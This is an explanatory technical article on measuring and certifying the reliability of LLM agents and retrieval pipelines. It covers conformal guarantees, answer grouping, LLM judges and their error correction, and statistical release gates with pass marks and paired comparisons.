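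Artificial queries can still be useful. Chroma, a company that makes a search database for AI applications, generated queries for a system in use at Weights & Biases. These gave performance figures close to those from real queries and revealed differences between models that a public benchmark missed. However, this is a vendor's study of document search in one production setting, and close agreement on an average is a weaker condition than exchangeability. Chroma also found that when it asked language models for new queries in the style of nine public datasets, they reproduced existing queries from all nine, some word for word.

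Mouzouni split each public benchmark at random, so his calibration and test questions were exchangeable. But a level of 94.6% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, guarantees nothing about how well a shop's agent answers customers' questions about refunds. Mouzouni acknowledges that such levels wouldn't transfer to different questions and tells practitioners to calibrate on questions from their own field. His guarantee also excludes users who choose their questions adversarially after seeing the calibration set. Updating the agent breaks exchangeability too, even if the questions stay the same.

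When the mix of live questions differs from the mix of calibration questions in a known way, *weighted conformal prediction* can correct for it. It weights each calibration question by its probability among live questions divided by its probability among calibration questions. Suppose half of 100 calibration questions concern shipping and half refunds, while 90% of live questions concern shipping. A shipping question has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a refund question a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the majority answer is right on 48 of the 50 shipping questions and 35 of the 50 refund questions, the plain accuracy is 83% and the weighted accuracy is 93.4%. If 90% of live questions concerned refunds instead, the weighted accuracy would be 72.6%.

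The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the 100 questions now carry about as much information as 61 equally weighted ones. It also needs the live proportions, which are easy to count for two topics but hard to estimate for free text. Weighting cannot make up for a type of question that is missing from the calibration set. The method also assumes that only the mix has changed and that the agent still handles each type of question as well as it did in the test. Mouzouni gives the formula as an extension but reports no experiment with it.

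### One average for easy and hard questions

Suppose the shop has solved the sampling problem and tested its agent on thousands of real requests. Of these, 95% are routine delivery questions, and the agent's majority answer is right on 98% of them. The other 5% come from customers who want to dispute a fraudulent charge, and there it is right on only 30%. The overall rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.946$$

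The certificate would show about 94.6%, and the coverage theorem would hold. But for customers with a fraudulent charge, the majority answer would still be wrong 70% of the time. A small test might miss the problem entirely, since a random sample of 50 questions has an 8% chance of containing no fraud questions.

Mouzouni lists the average guarantee as a limitation, but elsewhere he claims a "per-query guarantee" and presents the number of answers kept as a sign of each question's difficulty. In his main method, M\* is the same for every question. When it is 1, as it was for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the tool keeps one answer for every question, easy or hard. When it is 2, the sets of kept answers differ in size only because the model gave a single answer to some questions.

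Without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for each question separately. Vovk proved results of this kind in *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors* (2012), as did Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (2021). The next customer's exact question almost never appears among the calibration questions, so the test results would look the same whether the correct answer to it was "at shipment" or "at purchase". A method that must cover the correct answer in both cases has to include both, and the same reasoning applies to every other candidate. To promise 90% coverage on each individual question, it would have to include any given answer, however absurd, at least 90% of the time. The problem disappears only for questions that recur often enough to test individually.

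A guarantee for every sizeable group of questions is possible, but it requires high average coverage. Suppose the shop wants at least 90% coverage in any group that makes up 5% or more of its traffic, without naming the groups in advance. A group that failed more than 10% of the time would by itself push the overall failure rate above 0.5%, so an average coverage of 99.5% is enough. Foygel Barber and colleagues showed that no assumption-free method can do much better in general.

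*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* instead bounds the share of questions that can have poor coverage. One of its bounds uses Markov's inequality. If the average failure rate is 5.4%, at most 10.8% of questions can have a failure rate of 50% or more, because a larger share would push the average above 5.4%. The shop then knows that seriously unreliable questions are a minority, but it can't tell which questions those are.

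If the team can name the groups beforehand, it can calibrate each one separately, and the theorem then holds within each group. With 50 questions per group and typical results, the shop's single figure would become two:

| Group | Majority answers correct | Reliability level |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 49 of 50 | 96.1% |
| Fraudulent charges | 15 of 50 | 29.4% |

Calibrating each group separately takes more questions. A random draw would need about 1,000 requests to produce 50 about fraud, so the team would do better to search its logs for fraud questions and test that group on its own. At a 90% target, a group needs at least nine calibration questions before M\* can be finite, so smaller groups can't support a useful statement. The team also has to recognise a live question's group before it can attach the right figure, and a new kind of question has no group.

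### Questions the agent never gets right

Mouzouni set a coverage target of 90% and measured 70.7% for GPT-4.1 on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Coverage also fell short of the target on BigBench (79.2%) and MMLU (83.8%). These gaps are too large to be due to chance, and they seem to conflict with a theorem that supposedly holds for any agent.

His explanation is that the model can't solve some tasks at all. On 26.8% of the HumanEval tasks, none of its twenty attempts produced a working program, so no set of candidate answers drawn from them could contain a correct one. By the theorem, M\* should then be infinite. The preprint nevertheless reports M\* = 2, because the software caps it at the number of different answers observed. The theorem still holds, but only for a procedure that would not have returned a set here.

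Mouzouni supports this account with coverage on "solvable" questions, those with at least one correct answer in twenty attempts. Coverage on these questions is 96.7% on HumanEval, and he takes such high values to confirm that the calibration works. But the figure is almost bound to be high on this benchmark, because canonicalization turns every program into one of two answers, "pass" or "fail". The top two answers therefore include a pass whenever at least one of the ten programs works. At least one of ten programs worked on 58 of the 82 test tasks, and at least one of twenty worked on 60, and 58/60 is 96.7%. The figure compares ten attempts with twenty, so it provides very little evidence about calibration.

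The formal result behind the explanation is also too strong. Mouzouni counts a question as effectively unsolvable if the agent gets it right in fewer than one reply in K, and claims that M\* must be infinite once such questions exceed a share α of the total. But with K = 10, an agent that is right one time in eleven still has about a 61% chance of giving at least one correct answer in ten attempts. If 15% of questions were like this, the correct answer would be missing from only about 6% of the lists, and M\* could stay finite at α = 0.1.

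The preprint reports inconsistent coverage for GPT-4.1 on MMLU. The main results give 83.8% with M\* = 2, but the experiment with 100 random splits gives an average of 97.9%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and a comparison of scoring methods gives 98.0%. All three use the same model, benchmark, target and M\*, and Mouzouni doesn't explain the difference.

The lower figure fits the rest of the data better. The majority answer was right on 79.8% of the test questions, and the average set held 1.11 answers, so only about 11% of questions had a second answer, and coverage could reach about 91% at most. Leaving out the questions the model never solved would bring the MMLU figure close to 98%, but it would also have raised the GSM8K figure from 95.6% to 98.0%, and the GSM8K figure in the comparison of scoring methods is still 95.6%. Until Mouzouni resolves the discrepancy,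 the high MMLU values aren't good evidence that coverage holds.

The reliability level avoids most of this problem because it counts a missing answer as wrong. GPT-4.1's level on HumanEval was 69.9%, so a gate set at 90% would have blocked the model.

### Majority answers and single replies

The results so far apply to the winner of a vote among ten replies, but many services send each customer only one reply. Suppose every question has two possible answers and the agent picks the right one 70% of the time, independently on each attempt. The majority of ten replies is then right about 90% of the time, as calculated earlier. A large test would therefore give a reliability level close to 90%, although a customer who asks once gets a correct answer 70% of the time.

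The team could raise the level further without changing the agent. With 100 replies to each question, the majority answer would almost always be right and the certificate would approach 100%, but customers would still get the wrong answer three times in ten.

In Mouzouni's experiments the difference was much smaller. Voting helped GPT-4.1 most on GSM8K, but even there it lowered the error rate by only 1.8 percentage points, because most of the mistakes were stable. An agent that always gets the same nine questions in ten right and the tenth wrong scores 90% with or without voting.

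The method permits a 20-point gap, but the measured gaps come from only one model on short benchmark questions. An agent that searches documents or uses other programs can vary at more steps between attempts, so its gap could be larger. The team can check without sending another request, because it already has ten replies to each calibration question and knows the correct answer. It can calculate the share of correct replies for each question and average those shares. In the two-answer example, that average would be about 70%, which is the figure that applies to a customer who asks once.

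## What counts as a correct answer for agents, retrieval pipelines and custom APIs

All the figures so far assume that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In Mouzouni's proof, this is done by a function that takes a question and an answer and returns 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The theorem holds for any such function, even a badly chosen one. On GSM8K, an answer is acceptable if its final number matches the key, so a reply with faulty working and a correct final number counts as a success. If the shop accepted every reply that contains the words "at shipment", it would also accept the wrong answer "we never charge at shipment".

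### Three ways to group answers

Canonicalization groups replies before the vote. This requires decisions about what the replies mean, and each of the three kinds of grouper described in Cohorte AI's *Canonicalization* can get those decisions wrong.

Fixed rules are predictable, but they can discard the part of the answer that matters. TrustGate's rule for numbers takes the last number in the text unless it recognizes a format such as a boxed answer. As described, it would turn "Your refund is \$42.50 and will arrive within 5 days" into 5, and would do the same to a reply with the wrong refund. Cohorte AI also publishes a sample rule for medical diagnosis codes that recognizes at most two digits after the decimal point, although many codes in the American system have three. E11.621 means diabetes with a foot ulcer and E11.641 means diabetes with a hypoglycaemic coma. The sample rule cuts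 both to E11 and would count them as the same diagnosis.

For free text, the tool can convert each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group replies whose embeddings are similar enough. "You can return opened items" and "You can't return opened items" have opposite meanings but share almost every word, so the tool may group them together. A stricter similarity threshold might separate them but would also split rewordings of the same answer.

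A language model can instead reduce each reply to its core answer. In one of Cohorte AI's examples, "The answer is approximately 42.5" becomes "42.5", dropping "approximately". A model might likewise reduce the return policies "within 30 days if unopened" and "within 30 days, opened or not" both to "30 days".

Grouping reduced the number of candidate answers needed per question. With a 90% coverage target on BigBench, GPT-4.1 needed an average of 1.81 candidates when Mouzouni ranked the raw text and 1.10 after grouping. On MMLU the average fell from 1.41 to 1.11.

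The preprint recommends three checks on a grouper. First, the tester draws repeated samples from the replies, groups them again and compares the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Mouzouni requires at least 0.8. Second, the tester varies the similarity threshold slightly to see whether the winning answer changes. Both checks detect unstable grouping, but a grouper that makes the same mistake every time can pass them. Third, a person reads a random sample of groups, which is the only check that would catch the two diabetes codes.

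### Grouping errors that raise the score

Mouzouni argues that grouping errors can't invalidate the coverage guarantee. He says that merging wrong answers with right ones, or splitting the right answer across groups, only makes the sets of kept answers larger.

A simple counterexample is a grouper that labels every reply "correct". All ten replies to every question then agree, and the correct label always ranks first. With 50 calibration questions, the reliability level is 50/51, or 98.0%, for any system, even one that gives every customer the same irrelevant answer. M\* is 1, so the answer sets have the smallest possible size.

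This grouper satisfies the preprint's formal definition, which requires answers with the same meaning to share a group but doesn't require answers with different meanings to be in different groups. The theorem also holds, because the most frequent label on the next question will be "correct". However, its guarantee applies only to labels, so it doesn't give customers the guarantee they need about the answers.

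Whether an error is harmless depends on what the grouper merges or splits:

| Grouping error | Effect on the reliability level | Is the guarantee still true of real answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the correct answer | Can lower it | Yes |
| Merges two different wrong answers | Can lower it | Yes |
| Splits a wrong answer | Can raise it | Yes, for the majority answer |
| Merges a wrong answer with the correct one | Can raise it | Not necessarily |

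The claim fits the first two rows well. In the third, suppose the agent wrongly answers "at purchase" in six of ten replies, using three wordings twice each, and correctly answers "at shipment" in the other four. If the grouper treats the three wordings as different answers, "at shipment" becomes the most common answer. The guarantee holds because that answer is correct, but the level rises and a customer who asks once is still more likely to get the wrong answer.

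The last row is the dangerous case. Suppose the shop refuses opened items, and three replies out of ten say so, four say the shop accepts them, and three offer store credit. A grouper that merges the first two answers creates a group of seven that contains the correct one, so the question counts as a success even though four of the seven replies are wrong. According to the preprint's appendix, merging too much adds incorrect answers to the majority, which contradicts the claim in its main text.

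Mouzouni anticipates the related objection that a language model might favour its own answers when it also groups them. He recommends using fixed rules wherever possible and auditing the model's grouping on a separate sample. He adds that his grouping model ran at temperature zero, and compares it to a fixed function such as a text-matching rule. Temperature zero reduces random variation, but a fixed function can still be lenient every time. hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025) agrees that one model can usually do both jobs, provided its verdicts match human labels on a held-out set.

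His other reply is a test across model families, in which GPT-4.1 graded the answers of Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small as well as its own. He takes the similar coverage figures as evidence against self-preference. But of the three benchmarks that all these models took, only TruthfulQA used GPT-4.1 for grouping. GPT-4.1 received 96.8% there, against 85.3% for Llama and 84.8% for Mistral. On GSM8K, where a fixed rule extracted the final number, the three were within two points of each other. GPT-4.1 may simply be better at TruthfulQA, or it may have favoured its own answers. The coverage figures can't show which, because the same judge decided which answers were covered, but human labels for a few hundred of the TruthfulQA replies could.

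### When the vote counts grades

The vote on HumanEval was between only two answers, "pass" and "fail". If six out of ten programs pass, "pass" wins even if all ten programs are different, and in that case the service has no majority program to send to a customer. The vote on TruthfulQA also had two answers, with GPT-4.1 labelling each reply "correct" or "incorrect".

This works on a benchmark because the tests already exist. A customer's new programming request comes without tests, so the tool can't sort the replies into passes and failures unless it has a grader for that request. With one, the service could do better than a vote by running all ten programs and sending one that passes. At least one of GPT-4.1's ten programs worked on 70.7% of the held-back HumanEval tasks, compared with 64.6% for the majority vote.

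Voting on grades can also magnify a judge's leniency. Suppose a judge approves 60% of wrong replies, and its errors on differently worded replies are independent. If all ten replies to a question are wrong, the majority vote is still "correct" about 73% of the time, with ties broken by a coin toss. A judge that approved 82% of wrong replies would pass the question almost 99% of the time.

For code, a judge that only reads the program is a poor substitute for running it. GPT-4.1, as judge, approved 75 of the 82 HumanEval programs it read (91.5%), but only 53 (64.6%) passed the tests. Since it rejected only seven programs, it approved at least 22 of the 29 faulty ones. Mouzouni therefore excludes this benchmark from his comparison with judges. Cohorte AI has since removed code execution from the TrustGate package because running code written by a language model is a security risk. A team certifying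 a programming assistant has to build its own isolated test environment.

Tests that run code can also grade wrongly. Suppose the shop asks for a function that calculates delivery dates, and every test order is placed on a weekday. A program that mishandles Sunday orders passes all the tests. If one test also requires an exact error message that wasn't specified in the request, it rejects correct programs. Overly loose tests raise the reliability level and overly strict ones lower it. Adding more calibration questions of the same kind fixes neither problem.

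### Judges for retrieval pipelines

Many company assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. For these assistants, "correct" can also mean *adherent*, or supported by the retrieved documents. If the shop's help pages contain an outdated payment policy, the answer "at purchase" is adherent but false. If the search finds nothing useful and the model guesses "at shipment", the answer is true but not adherent. A certificate has to specify whether it counts true answers or adherent ones.

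Judging adherence requires reading the documents, so teams often use a language model to do it. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judges perform. The researchers work for Protom Group, an Italian company that uses the AGO gate in its consulting work. Their test data came from RAGBench, a public collection of about 100,000 questions with retrieved documents and answers, drawn from 12 datasets. RAGBench's adherence labels come from language models that its creators calibrated against human annotations, so the study measures the judges' agreement with labels that are good but may be wrong.

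Each judge gave every answer an adherence score between 0 and 1. The study summarizes these scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adherent answer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-adherent one. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1. In a pilot with 300 answers from three datasets, the inexpensive model gpt-4.1-nano had an AUROC of 0.563, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.495 to 0.631. Because the interval includes 0.5, the judge may have done no better than chance.

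In the full run, both judges scored the same 1,200 answers, 100 from each of the 12 datasets. This time gpt-4.1-nano reached 0.603, clearly above chance but still weak, and gpt-4o reached 0.783. The replies from gpt-4.1-nano showed no sign of this weakness. They were always in the required format and came with plausible explanations.

Even the better judge was uneven. A gate needs a yes or no, so Zeloni and colleagues counted scores of 0.8 or more as approvals and compared these verdicts with the labels. They used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for complete disagreement. For gpt-4o it ranged from 0.040 to 0.618 across the datasets:

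| Dataset | AUROC | MCC at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| msmarco | 0.859 | 0.618 |
| delucionqa | 0.800 | 0.166 |
| cuad (legal contracts) | 0.620 | 0.199 |
| emanual | 0.630 | 0.040 |

Together, the two measures help show whether the ranking or the threshold is at fault. On delucionqa, gpt-4o ranked the answers well but the threshold of 0.8 was badly placed, so a different threshold would probably help. On cuad, it could barely rank the answers, so no threshold would work well. The figures are imprecise, with only 100 answers per dataset, and newer judges may do better. Even so, the results vary so much between datasets that it is hard to justify validating a judge on one subject and trusting it on another.

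AGO therefore requires a new check of the judge for each field of use, with at least 100 human-labelled cases, before the judge's scores can block a release. Two people label the cases independently. Changing the judge model or its instructions invalidates the result.

In TrustGate's documentation, Cohorte AI recommends gpt-4.1-nano for grouping answers and matching them to the answer key, saying that the model only has to extract short strings and compare meanings. The AGO study doesn't test those simpler tasks, so it doesn't contradict the recommendation. With the `--auto-judge` option, however, a model has to decide which answers are right, which is much closer to the work gpt-4.1-nano did badly.

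### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two error rates. *Sensitivity*, q₁, is the probability that the judge approves a correct answer, and *specificity*, q₀, is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If the agent's true accuracy is θ, the judge approves a share

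$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

of the answers. Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

In one of the paper's examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%:

| True accuracy | Share the judge approves |
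|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

This judge scores weak agents too high and strong ones too low. A gate that compared raw approvals with a 90% pass mark would block a perfect agent roughly half the time. The correction recovers the true figure on average, except when the judge approves everything. In that case q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0, and the formula divides by zero because the verdicts contain no information about the agent.

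Someone still has to measure the two error rates by labelling answers by hand, and a weak judge may require more labelling than grading the agent directly. Suppose the agent's true accuracy is 80% and the shop wants a 95% confidence interval ten points wide. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives about 470 human-labelled answers for this judge, even with unlimited judge verdicts and the best mix of correct and incorrect answers. Grading the agent's answers by hand, without a judge, would take about 250. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would require only about 90.

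A team that releases new versions often will want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that this shortcut can reverse a comparison between versions. Suppose the judge above keeps its 90% sensitivity, but the shop's new version makes more convincing mistakes, and the judge rejects only half of them. The old version's true accuracy was 80% and the new one's is 76%. The judge approves 80.4% of the new version's answers. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 84%, so the new version appears four points better than the old one when it is four points worse.

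Fiedler found a reversal of this kind with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. He scored each judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, and one comparison that reused a single calibration gave a confident result in favor of the wrong model. In mathematics, where the judges' performance differed less between the two models, the estimates were relatively reliable.

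He recommends reporting the judge's quality separately for each model before trusting any corrected comparison. He also tested PPI++, which starts from the accuracy of a small human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's approval rate on the full test and on that sample. In his simulations, PPI++ remained much more stable with weak judges, but it generally needs new human labels for every model. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it remains unbiased when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes between the labelled sample and the test. That advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, which is a risky assumption when a new version writes differently from the last one. For a release gate, it is safer to label some of the new version's answers each time.

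### Certifying the parts of a pipeline

Long answers are hard to group, so Cohorte AI advises teams to certify each component of a pipeline separately. In its example, the retriever that finds documents scores 94%, the reranker that orders them scores 91%, and the generator that writes the answer scores 87%. Separate figures help an engineer find the weakest component, but they don't directly give the reliability of the whole pipeline.

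Suppose a customer gets a correct answer only when all three components succeed. If their failures are independent, the probability is

$$0.94 \times 0.91 \times 0.87 = 0.744$$

or about 74%. If failures never coincide, they affect 6% + 9% + 13% = 28% of questions, which leaves 72%. If they overlap as much as possible, the pipeline succeeds 87% of the time. Without information about how failures coincide, the three levels only place the pipeline between 72% and 87%.

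Even this range holds only if each component was tested on the inputs it receives in the pipeline. A generator that scores 87% with hand-picked documents may do much worse with those the retriever finds. It may also do better than the calculation allows, because it can sometimes answer correctly from memory when the search fails.

Multiplying levels that come from a vote can also overstate the live pipeline's reliability. As in the earlier two-answer example, a component that is right 70% of the time can earn a level of about 90%. Multiplying three such levels gives about 73%, but the live pipeline runs each component once, so the probability that all three succeed is 0.7³, or about 34%.

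A correct output is also harder to define in the middle of a pipeline. Cohorte AI's sample rule for retrievers sorts the retrieved documents' IDs and joins them into one string. Two searches agree only if they return exactly the same documents, so one harmless extra page counts as a different answer. If the payment policy appears on two help pages, the answer key has to list every acceptable combination of pages. The rule also discards the documents' order, which makes it useless for a reranker.

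Cohorte AI's advice on updates is inconsistent. The package page says that changes to the documents don't invalidate the retriever's certificate, while the page on canonicalization tells teams to certify the retriever again and keep the generator's certificate. The second is closer to the truth, but new documents also change what the generator reads, so teams still need to test the complete pipeline.

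### Agents that take several steps

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes a case in which an agent's final output looked fine but the steps behind it were wrong. The agent turned analysts' questions into database queries on a healthcare platform. A clinical reviewer asked for hospital readmission rates since January 2024 among patients with congestive heart failure on Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. The agent returned a plausible figure, but it had also included patients on Original Medicare, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes and started the period a year too early.

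The company's end-to-end evaluation missed all three errors because the query ran and the result was plausible. The figure was wrong, so a comparison with an independently calculated answer could have caught it. But such a comparison can also miss errors. If the test database contained only Medicare Advantage patients, a query that didn't filter by plan would still return the right number. The agent would pass the test, then return a wrong number on the full database.

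Thoughtworks recommends checking each stage against a written requirement. In this case, "Medicare Advantage" must become a particular filter in the query, the list of diagnosis codes must match the approved version, and the start date must be the one the user asked for. Each requirement has an owner and a set response to failure, such as blocking the affected data. The article is a consultancy's proposal and includes no data on how many errors these checks catch. Checks on intermediate steps can also be too strict, because an agent may reach a correct result by a route its testers didn't foresee. Testing conditions that every valid route must meet, such as selecting the right group of patients, is safer than requiring a fixed sequence of steps.

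An agent can also take the wrong action and still give a reply that looks correct. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to cancel one of her two orders. The agent cancels both and replies, "Your order has been cancelled." A grader that sees only the reply will probably approve it. To detect the mistake, the test has to compare the shop's records before and after the request and check that only the right order changed.

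Asking the same question ten times also becomes risky, because each request can have real effects. Ten requests for a refund could produce ten refunds. Or the first could succeed and the other nine fail because the money has already been returned, so the replies would no longer be independent attempts at the same task. The team needs a copy of the system that it can restore to its starting state before each attempt.

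### What a custom API leaves out

TrustGate can test any service with a web interface. For a custom service, the team uses a setting such as `response_path: "answer"` to specify which field of the response the tool should extract and grade. The shop's agent might return more than the reply text: the documents it used, the action it took, the amount of any refund and a flag that passes the customer to a human. If the tool extracts only the text, two responses with the text "I've processed your refund" count as the same answer, even if one refunds \$42.50 and the other \$425.

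A grader can also reject a good response. Suppose the agent can't tell whether a charge is fraudulent, so it writes "I can't confirm this" and sets the flag for a human. The shop may consider that the best possible response, but a grader that checks only the text may mark it wrong. A version that guesses confidently and never asks for help could then earn a higher reliability level than one that refers uncertain cases to a human.

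The team can avoid some of this by having the service put everything that matters into the extracted field. For refunds, the field could hold the order number, action and amount, and a custom grouping rule could require all three to match. The team would still need the payment records to confirm that the customer received the money, because the field shows only what the agent reported.

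## How a pass mark behaves in a release pipeline

Even with perfect grading, sampling error can cause a release gate to make two kinds of mistake. A *false pass* lets through a version that falls below the required standard, and a *false block* stops one that meets it.

### Fifty questions and a 90% pass mark

The shop draws 50 fresh questions at random from its customers' requests and sets the pass mark for the reliability level at 90%, which takes 46 correct majority answers. If the majority answer is right on a share p of all customers' questions, the chance of passing is

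$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=46}^{50}\binom{50}{k}p^k(1-p)^{50-k}$$

An agent with a true accuracy of 85% passes about 11% of the time. One at exactly 90% meets the standard but passes only 43% of the time, and one at 95% passes 90% of the time.

A stricter rule requires the 95% lower confidence bound to reach 90%. That takes 49 correct answers out of 50, because 46 out of 50 gives a bound of only 82.6%. The table shows the chance of passing under both rules, with 50 questions and with 500:

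| True accuracy | 50 questions, level (46 correct) | 50 questions, bound (49 correct) | 500 questions, level (451 correct) | 500 questions, bound (462 correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 11% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 3% | 48% | 4% |
| 92% | 63% | 8% | 94% | 41% |
| 95% | 90% | 28% | over 99.9% | over 99% |

The bound keeps the false-pass rate below 5% at any test size, but with 50 questions it blocks an agent that is 95% reliable almost three-quarters of the time. With 500 questions it hardly ever blocks that agent, but it still blocks one that is 92% reliable more than half the time. No realistic test can distinguish an agent at 89.9% from one at 90.1%, so a team has to decide how far below the pass mark a version must be before blocking it matters.

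A gate with several pass marks blocks more good versions, because each mark is another chance to fail. If a good version has a 90% chance of meeting each of five independent marks, it meets all five only 59% of the time. Removing duplicate measures simplifies such a gate. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* merged two of its measures after they ranked 38 test runs identically.

### Choosing the mark from the costs

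A round number like 90% says nothing about what each mistake costs. Suppose one in five of the shop's new versions is bad, with an accuracy of 85%, and the rest are good, at 95%. A false pass costs \$10,000 in refunds and lost customers, and a false block costs \$1,000 in delay. If b is the probability that a version is bad, given its test score, shipping is the cheaper choice when

$$b \times 10{,}000 < (1-b) \times 1{,}000$$

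which means when b is below 1/11, or about 9%. A version with 46 correct answers out of 50 has an 11% chance of being bad, so the shop should block it. With 47 correct, the chance is under 4%. The best mark changes with the ratio of the two costs:

| Cost of a false pass, relative to a false block | Correct answers needed out of 50 | Pass mark for the reliability level |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 45 | 88% |
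| 10 times as high | 47 | 92% |
| 100 times as high | 49 | 96% |

The share of bad versions matters too. If half of the new versions were bad, the middle row would require 48 correct answers.

Raising the pass mark from 46 to 47 lowers the average cost of the gate's mistakes from \$307 to \$284 per version. Testing with 500 questions lowers it to less than \$1. Cohorte AI estimates that the requests for such a test cost \$50 to \$100. Even after paying for those and the reviewer's time, the shop would gain far more from a longer test than from a better pass mark.

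Few teams write such costs down. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* sets its marks at 80% for task success and 95% for safety. It describes them as a balance between stability and deployment speed, found through pilot runs, and that balance is an implicit judgement about the same two costs.

### Comparing with the version already in use

When a gate blocks a release, customers keep the live agent, but a fixed pass mark doesn't depend on how accurate that agent is. A 90% mark tends to block a replacement that is right 88% of the time, even if the live agent is right only 85% of the time. The same mark may let through a replacement at 91% when the live agent is at 97%. A fixed mark suits a first release or a minimum that the shop has promised. For routine changes, comparing the new version with the old one is usually more useful.

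*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that lets a team write conditions combining the new version's accuracy, the old version's accuracy and the share of predictions that changed. One combination popular among the system's users required better accuracy and few changed predictions, so that customers wouldn't notice a sudden difference.

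CertOps compares each run with the latest run the team has tagged as its baseline, and fails the new version if its average score drops by more than a chosen amount. If there is no baseline yet, the tool skips the comparison and relies on its other tests. A comparison alone also allows slow decline. If each release can score up to five points below the last and then become the new baseline, the agent can lose 20 points in four releases without failing. Also requiring a fixed minimum score prevents this.

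The comparison works best when both versions answer the same questions. On most of them, both will be right or both wrong, which is no evidence that either version is better. *McNemar's test* therefore uses only the questions that exactly one version gets right. If the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that gets such a question right.

For example, suppose the old agent answers 450 of 500 questions correctly and the new one 440. If the new agent fixed 5 of the old agent's mistakes and made 15 new ones, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If it fixed 15 and made 25 new ones, chance would do so about 15% of the time. The scores are the same in both cases, but the evidence of a decline is stronger in the first.

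The number of questions needed depends on the gap δ between the two accuracies and on d, the share of questions on which exactly one version is right. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, the formula given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, comes to

$$N \approx 7.85 \times \frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

To detect a drop from 90% to 85%, the shop needs about 340 questions if d is 11%. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, d would be 22% and it would need about 680. Across 40 comparisons of public models, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. He also warns that a common shortcut, adjusting the output of a calculator for unpaired tests, gives half the correct number with three of the five formulas and tools he checked.

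*Mi-Memory* (2026), a paper on memory for personal AI systems, uses paired results in two stages. A candidate version first answers 50 to 100 questions, and the gate typically rejects it if its accuracy is more than two points below the current version's. If it passes, it takes the full test, where it must correct more wrong answers than it introduces. The first stage saves money but is noisy. With 50 questions, a two-point margin is one question. If two equally good versions disagree on 10% of questions, the first stage would reject the new one about a quarter of the time.

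A small test can also miss a real decline. Suppose the two versions differ in correctness on only 5 of 50 questions, and the new one is wrong on all 5. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so a gate that blocks only significant declines would let this version through. A cautious team can instead require evidence that the new version is at most, say, three points worse.

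*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tests its comparison gate by deliberately damaging the prompts for two support-ticket tasks. One variant lowered policy compliance by 97 percentage points on one task and 93 on the other, and the gate rejected both versions. Almost any gate would catch drops of that size. The gate also rejected a subtler variant that lowered compliance by eight points on one task and two on the other. That is more encouraging, but a gate that rejects a version over a two-point drop will also block many unchanged versions unless the test is large.

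### The AGO release-policy experiment

Zeloni and colleagues measured both kinds of error for the statistical part of their AGO gate. AGO can promote a version, block it, send it to a person for review, or declare it not evaluable because evidence is missing. The statistical part calculates a *regression risk*, the probability that the new version's success rate is more than three points below the old one's:

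$$\rho = P(p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{old}} - 0.03 \mid \text{results})$$

The release gate blocks the version if ρ is at least 0.8 and flags it for review if ρ is between a lower threshold and 0.8. The lower threshold is 0.4 in the "decision-grade" profile and 0.5 in the "balanced" one.

The experiment used simulated results. Half of the test cases were general and had a 90% chance of success under the old version. Another 30% were specific to the field (85%) and 20% were critical (80%). The new version was five points worse on every type of case, unchanged, or five points better. For each scenario and test size, the researchers simulated 1,000 pairs of runs. They compared AGO with a naive rule that promotes the new version if its observed success rate is no more than three points below the old one's. The table gives the results for the decision-grade profile:

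| True change | Test cases | Naive rule promotes | AGO promotes | AGO sends to review | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| 5 points worse | 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 41.3% | 23.6% |
| 5 points worse | 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 40.8% | 24.7% |
| 5 points worse | 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| 5 points worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
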